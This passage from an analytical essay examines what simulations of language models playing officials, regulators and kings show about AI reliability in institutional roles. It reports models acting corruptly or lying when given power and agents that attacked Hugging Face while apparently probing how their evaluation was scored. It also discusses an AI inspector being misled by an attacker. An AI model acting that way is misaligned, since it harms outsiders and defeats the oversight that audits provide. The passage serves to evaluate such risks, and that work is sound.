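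The conclusion does not hold when the three other Qwen models are included. The averages for the templates then range from 34 to 55 percent and the averages for the models from 17 to 77 percent, so which model holds office matters more than which constitution applies.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru explain the Qwen results by saying that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm weak constraints. But the 9-billion-parameter model was less corrupt than the 4-billion one, and Claude, which is far more capable than either, was the least corrupt.

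The best template also depends partly on the model. GPT-5 mini was most corrupt under the communist template, while Claude was most corrupt under the federal one. An evaluator who tests institutions with one model but staffs them with another could therefore choose the wrong institution.

These percentages are rough because each comes from only 8 to 12 runs. Claude's 40 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The scoring was reasonably accurate by comparison. When people judged 200 of the segments, they agreed with 82 percent of those the model had flagged as corrupt, and the model had flagged 74 percent of those they considered corrupt. The templates also differ in several ways at once, including the number of agents and the type of economy, so it is unclear from these results which feature reduced corruption.

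Corruption may also appear in these transcripts because the models are imitating accounts of powerful committees, which often include bribes. The researchers removed the political labels in extra runs with GPT-5 mini and saw a similar pattern, which is evidence against the labels being the cause. However, the model could still have recognised the kind of government from the rest of the description.

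### What simulated officials are evidence of

None of this is evidence about human officials. If a language model is lax when playing a regulator, that is evidence about that model in that role. It matters to an agency that plans to use the model, but it does not show whether a civil servant in Brussels will inspect thoroughly.

A simulation that matches human data can still mislead. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two models play 10,000 simulated people, with backgrounds based on national statistics, and offered each person two legal choices and a crime. In one of the four countries simulated, Llama 3.3 chose to attack someone in a bar 36 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5 did so 0.01 percent of the time. Qwen2.5's figure matches the country's official assault rate, but this may be a coincidence, as there is no reason for the two to be equal. The official rate is recorded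 assaults per head of population, while the simulated rate is the share of people who turn violent in one tense scene.

These results also go out of date quickly. Buscemi et al. and Balabanova et al. used GPT-4o, and none of these simulations includes the most capable models of late 2026. Newer models do not necessarily behave better, since GPT-5 lost the pool in every run with a king, while the older GPT-4o kept it in every run where the king could not lie.

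Incidents outside simulations can help fill the gap. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their evaluation was scored. Agents with that aim can do serious harm to outsiders without seeking money, power or their own survival.

### What an evaluator should assume

The best starting point is to measure how often a particular model, with particular instructions and powers, does the job properly in the role the institution would give it. In the earlier comparison of three institutions, verifiers did better than a sometimes captured agency if they were honest in more than about 59 percent of checks. Suppose the verifiers use an AI system for those checks, and someone tests it in ten trial audits with known answers.

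If the system reports honestly in all ten trials, its true rate of honest reporting is probably at least 69 percent. At that rate or higher, the verifiers score at least 58, against 54.5 for the agency, so the evaluator can choose the verifiers. If the system reports honestly in eight trials, its true rate could be from 44 to 97 percent, and the verifiers' score could be from 49 to 68. The evaluator should then compare that whole range of scores with the agency's score, or run more trials.

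The range should be even wider if the trials differ from the real work. A model may behave differently once it has the power to approve a release, as Gemini did when it played a king who could lie. A developer may also replace the model with a new version, which would make the old trials poor evidence. An evaluator comparing institutions that will last ten years cannot measure the models they will use, so she has to compare how well the institutions do across many possible dispositions.

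Someone who assumed the worst would decide the example without any trials, because verifiers whose AI system is never honest score 34 and lose. They would also reject a system that had passed a thousand audits. As with the builder's contract, the worst case is more useful for deciding which powers to withhold, such as an AI inspector's power to approve a dangerous model without a person's agreement.

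A designer planning for the worst case has to consider other failures besides self-interest. A system might pursue its assigned score too literally or follow an attacker's instructions, and many copies of it might make the same mistake. If five human inspectors each have a 20 percent chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about 0.03 percent of the time. Five copies of one model, each with the same 20 percent chance, could all miss it 20 percent of the time because their mistakes could coincide.
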